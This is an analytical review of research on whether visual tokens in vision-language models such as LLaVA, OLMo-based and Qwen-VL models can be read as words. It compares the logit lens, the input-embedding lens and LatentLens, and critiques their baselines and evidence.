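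The shape labels may also be part of the problem. To keep the list short, the researchers merged 20 shape descriptions into five, placing "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" under "triangular". The readout for a stop sign labelled octagonal therefore counts as good if "triangular" outranks "round", so a model that represents the sign's shape well could fail.

### Reading a colour or inferring it from the object

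Plates are usually white. A token that decodes to "plate" might also decode to "white" because the two often occur together in the training data, even if the network had no access to the colour of this plate.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Linear probes trained on grayscale versions of images could still predict each object's typical colour. The signal was related to the object's identity but not fully determined by it. Because the probes were trained, the result doesn't carry over directly to the logit lens, but it shows that information about a colour can be present when the colour itself is not. The "red" on the hat is better evidence of a visual readout than the "white" on the plate, since hats have no standard colour. Veikherman and colleagues' larger test doesn't separate objects in their typical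 colour from the rest.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* includes a test that avoids this difficulty by giving LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black images with no objects. In the intermediate layers, the visual tokens decoded to the correct colour word, out of the whole vocabulary, up to just over 20% of the time.

The prompt weakens this result somewhat. The question about the image's colour came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to the word "color", which could have pushed them towards colour words in general. The question could not have indicated which colour was correct, so at least the choice between red and blue had to come from the picture. The sample is also small, with 2,304 tokens from four images of 576 tokens each.

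Even at the best depth, nearly 80% of tokens from an all-red image decode to something other than "red". Most of those tokens presumably encode the colour in some form, because the image contains little else to encode. An attribute's absence from the logit lens output is therefore weak evidence that the tokens don't encode it.

### Attributes first in the image encoder

These depths all refer to layers of the language model, which a visual token reaches after passing through the 24 layers of the image encoder. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what the encoder's layers contribute by cutting the encoder off after a chosen layer and sending the result through the connector into the language model. They always decoded at layer 25 of the language model because meaningful words were clearest there. That layer is close to Neo and colleagues' average of 25.7.

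With only the first few encoder layers in place, most tokens decoded to punctuation or blank space. Li and colleagues then counted attribute words and object names among the decoded words for 50 images, using lists they had drawn up for each object. Attribute words such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5, peaked at around layer 15 and then dropped suddenly, as names such as "bear" and "rock" replaced them.

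They also used the decoded words to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image, answering "yes" if the object's name or a synonym was decoded from any token. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 50%, until around encoder layer 12 and then began to rise.

Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder first recognises local features and then combines them into objects. Stopping the encoder early complicates this conclusion, because the connector was trained to translate the encoder's final output. A meaningless readout from an earlier layer may therefore reflect a bad translation rather than a lack of information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a separate connector for each layer would be more rigorous, but argue that the existing one should work because the final output is a running sum that contains every earlier layer's output. That makes the method reasonable, though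 the final output also includes everything the later layers add, and the connector may depend on those additions.

In the encoder, attributes appear before names, whereas in the language model the names of the hat and the bowl appear before their attributes. These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. When a name overtakes "yellow" at the top of the encoder's ranking, "yellow" remains further down, and Veikherman and colleagues' scores indicate that the correct colour usually still outranks the other colours there. The sudden drop in attribute words therefore doesn't mean that the encoder discards the attributes.

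### Counts and relations

The apple example is the only direct evidence on counts, and it suggests an artifact. Veikherman and colleagues left counting out of their experiments. They note that counting cars requires grouping the evidence into separate cars without counting any twice, which a score for individual words doesn't do.

Relations such as "to the left of" are even less explored. Evidence for a cat in one region and a dog in another doesn't establish which is on the left, and it isn't clear at which token the word "left" should appear. Li and colleagues studied spatial relations in vision-language models, but they analysed how the encoder represents positions and did not look for relation words in the readout. None of these experiments shows that a relation becomes readable at any depth.

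### Why words appear at all

Neo and colleagues explain these readouts using 2022 research on text models by Mor Geva and colleagues. On this account, a transformer builds its predictions by promoting concepts in vocabulary space. Each MLP adds vectors to the running sum, and many of those vectors raise the scores of a group of related words when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. After enough updates in a similar direction, one word has the highest score, as "cat" did in the invented example.

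Neo and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may carry over from text to images, even though the model received images only during fine-tuning. This would explain why matches increase with depth, and would fit the results for image classifiers, where late MLPs made strong updates towards particular classes.

The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover why the network should promote words that describe a visual token's own contents, rather than candidates for the next word as it does in text. It is also untested for LLaVA, because Neo and colleagues decoded the whole hidden state and did not measure which parts came from the MLPs and which from attention.

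It also doesn't explain why the match peaks before the last layer. When Llama-3 outputs Chinese, its hidden states stay close to English words for many layers and shift to Chinese only at the end. Visual tokens may likewise pass through a stage where their meaning is easy to read, before the last layers convert them into a form used to predict the next word. The punctuation at layers 26 to 28 would fit this explanation, since commas and articles are common next tokens, but nobody has tested it directly.

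Visual tokens may seem to decode late partly because of the lens used. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary logit lens with a version that first transforms the hidden state using weights from the model's attention heads. In recent models such as Qwen3-VL, the ordinary lens distinguished objects well only in late layers, while the transformed version produced fitting words from layer 0. At least in those models, much of what the ordinary lens decodes only in late layers is already present when the visual tokens enter the language model.

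## Are visual tokens already word-like when they enter the language model?

Few visual tokens are word-like when they enter the language model. At that point, about 2% of those on a labelled object have the object's name among their nearest word vectors, and the share reaches about 10% after the seventh layer. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured these shares in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* with a lens designed for the model's input, where earlier researchers had mostly assumed there was nothing to measure.

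### The soft-prompt view

A language model normally looks up each word of its prompt in the input embedding matrix W_E, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry, and passes the matching vectors to the first layer. A soft prompt skips the lookup and uses vectors learned in training, which can lie anywhere in the embedding space, including far from every word's vector.

A language model can use the vectors a connector produces whether or not they match any word. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, trained a single linear layer to map features from a frozen image encoder into the input space of GPT-J, a frozen text model with 6 billion parameters. They described the mapped features as soft prompts that do not correspond to discrete language tokens. With CLIP as the image encoder, GPT-J's captions still named the right animal in 59% of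 pictures from a set covering 50 kinds of animal, compared with 0.4% for an untrained encoder.

The evidence that soft prompts are unreadable comes from text models. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes a simple way to translate a soft prompt back into text by replacing each vector with the nearest vocabulary token. The result can be gibberish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* gives the example of a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise. Its nearest vocabulary entries include "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals" and a Korean word for "became", all with a cosine similarity of around 0.09, where 1 means the same direction. Bailey et al. (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that direct comparisons may mislead.

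Neo et al. based their doubts about decoding connector outputs on Merullo et al. and Bailey et al., but neither source quite shows that the outputs are meaningless. Merullo et al. described a format, and Bailey et al. studied soft prompts that replace text. The difference could matter because a soft prompt for concise answers only has to produce one behaviour, whereas a connector has to convey which objects are in any given image. There was also some evidence from images, which *LatentLens* summarises as suggesting that visual tokens are rarely interpretable through their nearest input embeddings.

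### A lens for the input

Fan and colleagues' method, EmbedLens, is an input-embedding lens. It compares a visual token h with the input embedding eᵢ of every vocabulary entry:

similarity = (h · eᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖eᵢ‖).

This is the cosine similarity, and the lens keeps the five entries with the highest values. In an invented example, the visual token is (3, 0, 4) and the embedding of "bus" is (0, 0, 2). Their dot product is 8 and their lengths are 5 and 2, so the similarity is 0.8. Multiplying the visual token by ten leaves the result at 0.8, so the unusual length of visual tokens doesn't distort the comparison.

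The logit lens is harder to interpret here. If it decodes "bus" at layer 20, the word may reflect what the connector delivered or what 20 layers of the language model added. If it yields nothing at the input, the unembedding matrix may not fit the token's format. Words enter the model as rows of W_E, so W_E is the natural matrix for checking what the connector delivers. This advantage is lost at later layers, where Fan and colleagues also apply their lens, because a match there can again come from the language model's own processing.

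Fan and colleagues compared the two lenses by checking at each layer whether the object labels of COCO images appeared in the top five entries of any visual token. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Across these models, the input-embedding lens found the correct labels more often than the logit lens in the shallow and middle layers. They conclude that visual tokens already encode much of the object information before the language model processes them.

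A match in the top five of any token is a lenient criterion. With 576 visual tokens, each image yields 2,880 candidates. Even if these were random entries from a vocabulary of 32,000, a given label would turn up in about 9% of images. More seriously, one matching token anywhere in the image is enough. If an object covers 96 tokens and each has an independent 2% chance of matching, at least one will match in 86% of cases, although on average 98% of the tokens do not. The same rule applies to both lenses, so leniency alone doesn't explain the difference between them. It may still favour a lens that returns more varied words, because each image then yields more distinct candidates.

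The counts per token are more informative. Fan and colleagues got the 2% at the input and the 10% after layer 7 by counting how many visual tokens inside each object's bounding box returned its label. Even 2% is well above chance, since five random entries would include the label about 0.02% of the time. A better baseline would use labels from other images, because a common label such as "person" might be close to many visual tokens whatever the picture shows.

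These shares are not comparable with Neo and colleagues' 23.7% for the logit lens, because the two tests used different objects, layers and scoring rules. Bounding boxes also contain background, which lowers the share in the newer test.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

The many tokens that don't match an object's name may hold other information about the image, or none. Fan and colleagues looked for tokens without image content by clustering those that LLaVA-1.5's connector produces. They put tokens in the same cluster if their cosine similarity with a chosen anchor token was at least 0.9. Some clusters reappeared almost unchanged from one image to the next. From these patterns, they distinguished sink, dead and alive tokens, and estimated that only the alive ones, about 60% of the total (roughly 346 of 576), carry information about the particular image.

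An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention despite having little content. Fan and colleagues studied sinks from the image encoder, which have unusually long vectors in its last layer, and sinks that form inside the language model. In 1,000 random images, the average encoder sink had a cosine similarity above 0.99 from one image to another. The language model's sinks only start to behave as sinks after layer 2, when their hidden states turn sharply towards that of the start-of-text marker, but their similarity across images is already above 0.95 when they enter the model. The vocabulary entry closest to them is "jav", and the one closest to the encoder sinks is "igh", neither of which describes anything visible.

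Dead tokens are also nearly the same in every image, but they receive less than 8% of the attention from text to visual tokens at any layer. They form the largest cluster, with around 30% of all visual tokens, and their nearest entries tend to be punctuation or pieces of words. Their hidden states hardly change through the language model. Fan and colleagues trace them to the late layers of the image encoder, where they separate from the other tokens at around layer 21.

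The remaining tokens are alive. They lie closer to the word embeddings than the dead ones do, and all the object matches should come from them. To test whether the groups differ in importance, Fan and colleagues removed tokens before they entered LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured its scores on four kinds of benchmark. Higher is better in every column.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
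|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| An equal number of alive tokens, chosen at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both conditions remove the same number of tokens but have opposite effects. Nearly all of the gain from removing dead tokens comes from the object localization tests.

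Dead tokens make up about 30% of the input and alive tokens about 60%, so the test in the last row deleted roughly half of the alive tokens. The average still fell by only 2.6 points, which means a stable score after a removal can't prove that the removed tokens were empty. Their information may also exist elsewhere, or the benchmarks may not require it.

This caution applies especially to the sinks. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo et al. (2026) report substantial improvements in mathematical, logical and geometric reasoning from methods that explicitly use the image encoder's sink tokens. Highly similar vectors could also carry different content, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, and the difference could depend on the image. However, when Neo and colleagues replaced the few visual tokens whose vectors were exceptionally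 long, about three per image, LLaVA-1.5 lost only 0% to 5% of its correct object identifications. The two results are consistent if encoder sinks hold some information about the whole image that an unmodified LLaVA barely uses for simple questions about objects.

It is also doubtful that the three groups apply widely. Fan and colleagues describe "a consistent token structure across models" in their abstract, and LLaVA-1.5-13B does show nearly the same clusters as the 7B version. But according to their supplementary material, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL do not show the repetitive clusters. Fan and colleagues suspect that the clusters come mainly from LLaVA's CLIP encoder and that newer encoders produce more varied tokens. The estimate that 40% of visual tokens carry no image content is therefore best read as a result about LLaVA-1.5. The label-matching result has broader support because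 that test included Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

### How much fits into one patch?

A token's nearest words can include an object, its colour and a number. To find out whether a model can use several attributes from one patch, Fan and colleagues made 70 test images, each with a single object or piece of text small enough to fit into one patch. They asked about the object or text, its colour and the number of items. For a tiny bus, they asked whether there is a bus in the image, what colour the vehicle is and how many buses there are.

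Fan and colleagues report that the model correctly recognised six objects in the group of 30 object images, and gave the correct colour and number for five of those six. So one patch can supply enough information for all three answers, but recognition often failed. The questions also offer some help, since "Is there a bus in the image?" names the object and the correct count in the published examples is always one. Fan and colleagues state that typical object colours cannot explain the correct colour answers, although their published example is a yellow bus.

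The model could read the printed strings "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack" from a single patch, but accuracy dropped substantially for strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the language model splits into several vocabulary entries. Perhaps a visual token can resemble one vocabulary entry more easily than a sequence of them. Familiarity could also explain the drop, since "Jack" is a common name and "gb" is not a word.

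Colour was less reliable. When the text and its background had different colours, the model's wrong answers tended to be the background colour. In one example, the model answered "green" when asked about the colour of a 9. The input-embedding lens returned words such as "9", "nine" and "integer" for the digit's token, but nothing related to green at any layer. When the researchers recoloured the digit blue, the model still answered "green". Its answer changed only when they changed the background, so the colour evidently came from the digit's surroundings.

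Fan and colleagues interpret the benchmark as evidence that single alive tokens hold rich information before the language model processes them. The test does not quite support this, because even when an object fits into one patch, the image encoder may have spread some of the information about it to neighbouring tokens. A stricter test would keep the object's own token and replace all the others with an average token.

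### Do visual tokens belong in a later layer?

Even when visual tokens carry useful information, the input may not be the layer that suits them best. Fan and colleagues found that alive tokens are much longer than word embeddings and closer in length to hidden states in the middle layers. The same update changes the direction of a longer vector less. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to a hidden state turns it by 27 degrees if the state has length 2, but by only about 1 degree if it has length 50. The early layers should therefore have little effect on the direction of visual tokens, and Fan and colleagues observed that these tokens do change less than text tokens there.

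Fan and colleagues then multiplied the visual tokens by 0.01 before passing them to the language model. The early layers changed these smaller tokens about as much as they change words, but the model understood images less well. They infer that the connector makes its vectors long so that they bypass early processing. That is possible, but the language model had received only long visual tokens in training, so a hundredfold reduction might have harmed it anyway. Vectors of similar length can also point in different directions.

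In a more direct test, Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which visual tokens enter at a later layer instead of the first.

| Where visual tokens enter | General questions | Locating objects | Average of all four kinds of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, as in the original | 58.7 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| Layer 4 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| Layer 5 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| Layer 6 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
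| Layer 8 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Layer 10 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

Skipping a few layers does little harm to performance and seems to help the model locate objects. Fan and colleagues call this mid-layer injection, but layer 5 is still early in a 32-layer language model, and the scores are already lower at layers 8 and 10. The best average is only 0.6 points above the original, which could partly reflect differences between training runs. Because these versions had further training, the results show that a model can learn to use visual tokens that enter later, but not that the original connector's tokens would fit a later layer unchanged.

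Fan and colleagues found that connectors feeding later layers did not learn to produce more word-like tokens. The share of tokens that matched an object's label on entry was nearly the same for every entry layer from the input to layer 10. With late entry, the share then rose over more layers than in the original. So the rise from 2% to 10% does not seem to require the first seven layers in particular, but most tokens that come to match a word do so only after some processing by the language model. The answers may not always depend on that change, because scores on several kinds of task barely fell when Fan and colleagues trained versions without some of the updates to visual tokens.

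## How much does the answer depend on the lens?

The share of visual tokens that appear interpretable depends a great deal on the lens. In a comparison of 15 vision-language models, the logit lens returned a fitting word for 24% of visual tokens, the input-embedding lens for 32%, and a newer method called LatentLens for 68%. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, who introduced the method in *LatentLens*, conclude that the two older lenses substantially underestimate how interpretable visual tokens are.

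Results across layers also differ with the newer lens, LatentLens. Neo and colleagues used the logit lens and found that LLaVA's visual tokens became more interpretable from layer to layer. With LatentLens, most tokens already match a fitting word at the input, and the share stays fairly level after that. If this holds up, much of the apparent rise in interpretability with depth was due to the logit lens.

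### One recipe, three sets of reference vectors

All three lenses follow the same recipe. They start from a list of candidate descriptions, each with its own reference vector rⱼ. The lens scores a hidden state h against every reference vector,

sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ),

keeps the k highest scores and returns the descriptions that belong to them. The lenses differ only in the similarity function f and in the reference vectors, which also determine the possible descriptions.

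| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-embedding lens | rows of the input embedding matrix | cosine | a vocabulary entry |
| Logit lens | rows of the unembedding matrix | dot product | a vocabulary entry |
| LatentLens | stored hidden states of words in captions | cosine | a word and the caption it came from |

Krojer and colleagues see two weaknesses in the older lenses. Each lens compares hidden states from every layer with a single fixed matrix, although a hidden state halfway through the model may not resemble the model's input or output. The lenses can also return only vocabulary entries, many of which are word fragments. A further problem is that each entry has only one row in the matrix, so the row for "stories" has to represent both fairy tales and the floors of a building.

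Only a lens that stores words in context can distinguish between two meanings of the same word. Suppose a visual token over an office block has the hidden state (1, 2, 2), and the input embedding of "stories" is (2, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 2/(3 × 2) = 0.33, whichever meaning is intended. Inside the language model, the word's hidden state changes with the sentence. It might be (1, 2, 0) in "a building with many stories", which has a similarity of 0.75 to the visual token, and (2, −1, 0) in "bedtime stories", which has a similarity of 0.

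### How LatentLens finds a match

Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described regions of photographs with phrases such as "the door of a pickup truck". They ran every caption through the language model under study and stored the hidden states of its tokens at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To save space, they kept at most 20 randomly chosen states per vocabulary entry at each layer. This left roughly 2.5 million vectors for 26,862 entries.

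The lens decodes a visual token by computing its cosine similarity to the stored states from all eight layers and returning the five closest. The visual token and its match can come from different layers. For one patch on a church tower, the lens returned "clocks" from the caption "large tower with clocks". If the match is only a fragment of a word, the caption contains the full word, so "elf" can be expanded to "belfry".

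The causal mask applies to the captions too, so a stored state reflects only the words up to that point. The state for "clocks" can contain information about the tower in "large tower with clocks" but not in "clocks on a large tower".

Building the index for one language model, a step the logit lens doesn't need, took about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes of storage. Searching the index then takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

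The captions are often helpful, but their details can't be taken literally. In a sample of 50 successful matches, Krojer and colleagues judged that the caption described the patch better than the word alone in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. They also had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the captions for 20 visual tokens and kept the versions with the highest similarity. For 17 of the 20, a rewritten caption matched better than anything in the corpus. In one case, "grand arched beige building" matched better than the original "A white and black peaked building with a peaked roof". The original was only the closest caption available, so the colours it mentioned were not evidence about the patch.

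### A controlled comparison

Most published vision-language models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one is more readable than another. Krojer and colleagues therefore built nine models from three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) and three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, a three-layer MLP, on 96,000 examples of images with long captions. They left the language model's weights unchanged from its text training, so any resemblance between visual tokens and the language model's word states had to come from the encoder and the connector.

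Including DINOv2 helps test whether visual tokens resemble words only because the encoder was trained with captions. DINOv2 learned from images alone, whereas CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. If caption training were the only reason for the resemblance, the DINOv2 models should do much worse.

The researchers used GPT-5 to score the readouts. They gave it the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five words a lens had returned. For LatentLens, they showed only the words without the captions, partly for fairness and partly because whole sentences led GPT-5 to make associations where none might exist. GPT-5 labelled each fitting word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea or activity) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words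 received a label.

This test accepts many more words than one that counts only exact object names. For a token on a yellow bus, "yellow", "driving" and the name of a tree across the street would all pass. This explains why the input-embedding lens could score 34% to 62% for the OLMo models from the input onward, while Fan and colleagues found the correct object label for only about 2% of tokens on an object.

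Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 readouts from all three lenses. The two agreed in 84.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, so the judge's agreement with the annotators was roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is respectable for such a subjective task. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and the published figure pools the three lenses, so readers can't tell from it whether the judge was more lenient towards one of them.

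### What happens from layer to layer

With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of visual tokens were interpretable in the early layers of all nine models. The share then rose steeply in most models, reaching 60% to 80% in the OLMo models at layers 24 and 30. Llama3 with DINOv2 or SigLIP and Qwen2 with SigLIP showed no comparable rise. A researcher who used only the logit lens on one of these three models would have concluded that visual tokens never become readable.

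Results from the input-embedding lens depended less on depth and more on the language model. It gave fitting words for at least 34% of tokens in the OLMo models, 20% to 50% in the Llama3 models, and fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models.

With LatentLens, almost all of the nine models stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer, though some OLMo versions dropped to around 53% at the last layer. Krojer and colleagues decoded 100 random patches per model and layer, so each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. Small changes from layer to layer may therefore be noise, but the gap between the lenses in the early layers is far too large to be explained that way.

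The DINOv2 models scored about as well as the others, so visual tokens can end up near words even if the encoder never learned from text. The connector, trained on captions, can bring them there.

The kinds of words matched change little with depth. Nouns make up 45% to 50% of the matches throughout, and 65% to 75% of the interpretations are concrete. Colour words fall from 5–6% of matches in the early layers to about 3% in the late ones, while words for shape and texture stay below 1%. Some of this probably reflects the corpus, because captions of image regions mostly name things. The low share of shape words therefore does not show that visual tokens contain almost nothing about shape.

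### Training a better logit lens did not help

An obvious reply is that the logit lens fails in early layers only because their hidden states are in a different format, which a small correction could fix. The tuned lens, developed for text models in 2023, is such a correction. For each layer it learns a matrix W and a vector b, and it replaces the hidden state with

ĥ = h + Wh + b

before applying the unembedding matrix. Training adjusts W and b until the resulting word probabilities are as close as possible to those at the model's last layer.

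Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses for the three models with the lowest logit-lens scores and the one with the highest, using about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

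The correction helped slightly in one model and made the readout worse in the other three. In OLMo with CLIP, it improved the early layers but lowered scores by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31.

The training target probably explains much of this. A tuned lens learns to reproduce what the last layer would output at the same position. Visual tokens never had a target word in training, so that output may be a comma or a piece of computer code, and an accurate lens will reproduce it.

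### "Couch" becomes "potato"

The difference between the lenses is unusually clear on images of printed text, because the correct word for each patch is known. When Krojer and colleagues gave OLMo with CLIP an image containing written words, LatentLens returned the words in the image, while the logit lens returned plausible next words, such as "potato" where LatentLens gave "couch".

The logit lens is working as designed here, since text training moves the hidden state at each word towards the next word. A visual token over the printed word "couch" apparently resembles the word closely enough that the later layers process it the same way, so the lens reads out "potato". In one respect this is good evidence that visual tokens behave like words, but it would be a mistake to take the readout as a description of the patch, which contains no potato.

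LatentLens avoids the problem because it labels each reference vector with the word it came from. In the late layers, the stored state for "couch" in a caption has presumably also moved towards the next word, but it is still labelled "couch", so a visual token that has moved in the same direction still gets the right label.

The printed words also lend some support to the idea that the punctuation and articles reported in *When Language Overwrites Vision* are next-word predictions, because they show that such predictions occur on visual tokens. With an ordinary photograph, however, nobody can tell whether "in" decoded from a patch of refrigerator is a prediction or noise.

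In the same test, LatentLens readouts for images of text consist of generic words such as "screenshot" when the model is DINOv2. This reflects a limit of the DINOv2 models, which evidently convey that a patch contains text but not which words.

### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens stores word states from several layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing a visual token resembles most. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input tend to lie closest to words from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, and not the first layers, as one might expect. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap.

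In OLMo with SigLIP, most of the nearest word states for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. From about layer 8 onward, visual tokens matched word states from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the nearest word states came from layer 16, whatever layer the visual token was in. This leap to a later layer also appears in the six published models that the researchers tested, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it reaches only layer 4.

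Krojer and colleagues attribute the leap to the image encoder, which has already put each patch in context before the language model receives it. A word enters the language model without context, so the first layers have to compute its meaning in the sentence. Consistent with this explanation, word vectors change quickly inside the language model, and by layer 4 their similarity to their starting vectors has often dropped below 0.4. For visual tokens in the nine controlled models, it often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers.

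This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that visual tokens can enter LLaVA a few layers late with little loss in performance. It may also explain why the input-embedding lens misses so much, since that lens compares visual tokens with words that have no context yet.

The index omits the input embeddings and contains only eight layers, so "closest to layer 8" means closer to layer 8 than to layer 4 or 16. Visual tokens may appear stable because their vectors are long, often ten to a hundred times the length of word vectors, as much as because of how developed their content already is.

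Another possible explanation for the models in which one layer is always closest is that all word states at that layer, say layer 16, share a large common component. If visual tokens contain it too, that layer will come out closest regardless of what the patch shows. Krojer and colleagues checked for one version of this problem, in which a few extreme coordinates dominate the cosine similarity, and found no systematic sign of it. In the visual tokens with the largest norms, the large values were spread evenly over thousands of coordinates. But a common component could also be spread evenly. Subtracting each layer's average word state before the search would show whether the leap remains.

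### Is a match too easy to find?

LatentLens searches millions of vectors, while the older lenses search a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or somewhat more. A large enough pool will always contain something that fits, so the pool's size is a fair objection to the 68% figure.

The corpus-size test largely answers this question. Krojer and colleagues randomly reduced the pool for three of their models and measured the average over four layers.

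| Share of the pool | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

At 0.1%, the pool contains only a few thousand vectors, far fewer than the rows the older lenses can choose from. Yet the score is well above the averages of the two older lenses, so the number of candidates can't be the main reason for the difference.

The difference in candidate words is harder to dismiss. Every word in the index comes from a description of a photograph, while the older lenses draw from the whole vocabulary, which includes fragments and programming terms. Their failures in the published examples include ".DropDownL" and "CascadeType". A random word from a photo caption is much more likely to suit a random photograph than a random vocabulary entry. Restricting the older lenses to words that occur in the captions could separate this advantage from the quality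 of the lens, but the published controls don't include that comparison.

They do include several retrained versions of OLMo with CLIP, all decoded with LatentLens. The last column shows how many of its five words each version shares with the original for the same patch.

| Change | Interpretable tokens | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector in place of the MLP | 72.1% | 2.1 |
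| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained along with the connector | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained to answer "top" or "bottom" in place of captions | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| The same, with the language model trained too | 42.1% | 0.0 |

The high scores don't depend on a particular connector or on long captions, but the individual words are less stable. Changing only the random seed replaced half of the top five words, usually with similar concepts, so a single surprising word on one patch is weak evidence.

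The versions in the last two rows learned only to classify whether an object was in the upper or lower half of the image, and none of their nearest words matched those of the original. The judge still accepted about 40% of their tokens, because generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside" suit many patches. Such words also appear in the main results, where the most frequent abstract match was "foreground", followed by "background". A score of 68% should therefore be compared with a baseline like the 38% here, not with zero.

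A different control gives a lower floor. After 100 training steps, when the connector had seen only 800 examples, the same judge rated 11.7% of tokens as interpretable using the same captions. After 1,000 steps, the share was 67% in the first two layers but only 17% in the deeper ones. LatentLens can therefore return poor matches even with millions of captions available. Which floor is fairer depends on what an uninformative visual token looks like. A simpler and more direct baseline would be to give the judge the words decoded from one image together with a patch from another.

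Further evidence comes from the modified logit lens of Feucht and colleagues, which uses no captions at all. To build it, they looked for attention heads that a vision-language model needs to transcribe a printed word. They placed random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and measured how strongly each head's output pointed to the right word. Removing the top 10% of heads destroyed the model's ability to do the task. They then added up the matrices that determine what these heads output when they attend to a position. The result is a single matrix L, which they apply before the unembedding matrix:

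p = softmax(W_U · norm(L h)).

The researchers chose the heads for reading text, but the lens also works on image patches without text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a patch of sky decodes to "cloud" at layer 0, and a patch with the printed word "PATHWAY" decodes to "pathway" rather than the word after it.

Feucht and colleagues rebuilt LatentLens for four models and scored it and their own lens with the same GPT-5 rule. The two lenses scored about the same on three models, but on LLaVA-NeXT-34B their own lens scored 40.5 points higher on average across layers. High scores in the early layers are therefore possible with the full vocabulary, which makes it less likely that the caption corpus produced the result. The comparison used only 100 patches per model, and it is not fully independent because Krojer is an author of both papers.

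In *LatentLens*, Krojer and colleagues showed that a low score under the logit lens doesn't mean that visual tokens lack readable content. The same was true of a low score under LatentLens in LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

### Similar to a word, but used like one?

None of these scores measures whether the language model uses the resemblance, a limitation that Krojer and colleagues acknowledge. When a reviewer asked how they knew that the decoded words influence the model's behavior, their short answer was "we don't". They had tried removing 30% of the tokens, either the more interpretable or the less interpretable ones, to see which removal damaged the captions more. Some language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

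In their data, 77.4% of visual tokens were interpretable in Llama3 with DINOv2, compared with 62.3% in Llama3 with SigLIP, but the DINOv2 model's captions scored only 4.5 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for the SigLIP model. So a model can describe an image badly even when its visual tokens resemble fitting words. Perhaps the words fit only loosely, or the captions depend on details that the nearest words don't capture.

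The limitation matters most for Krojer and colleagues' suggestion that language models adapt to images so easily because visual tokens arrive in a form that resembles words in context. That is plausible, but it requires the model to rely on the resemblance. Cosine similarity can't show this because it covers all directions of a vector, including any that later layers ignore. Feucht and colleagues have some causal evidence for their lens, since changing visual tokens along the directions it picks out also changes the captions of Qwen3-VL models. Nobody has reported a comparable test for LatentLens.

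### In what sense visual tokens are in vocabulary space

If "vocabulary space" means the rows of the model's input or output matrix, most visual tokens are not in it when they enter the language model. OLMo's come closest, but even with CLIP their similarity to the nearest input embedding was only about 0.07 to 0.15. Some tokens approach the output matrix later, at a depth that depends on the model and the object, as Veikherman and colleagues saw with the plate and the hat. By then, the words decoded from them may already be predictions of the next word.

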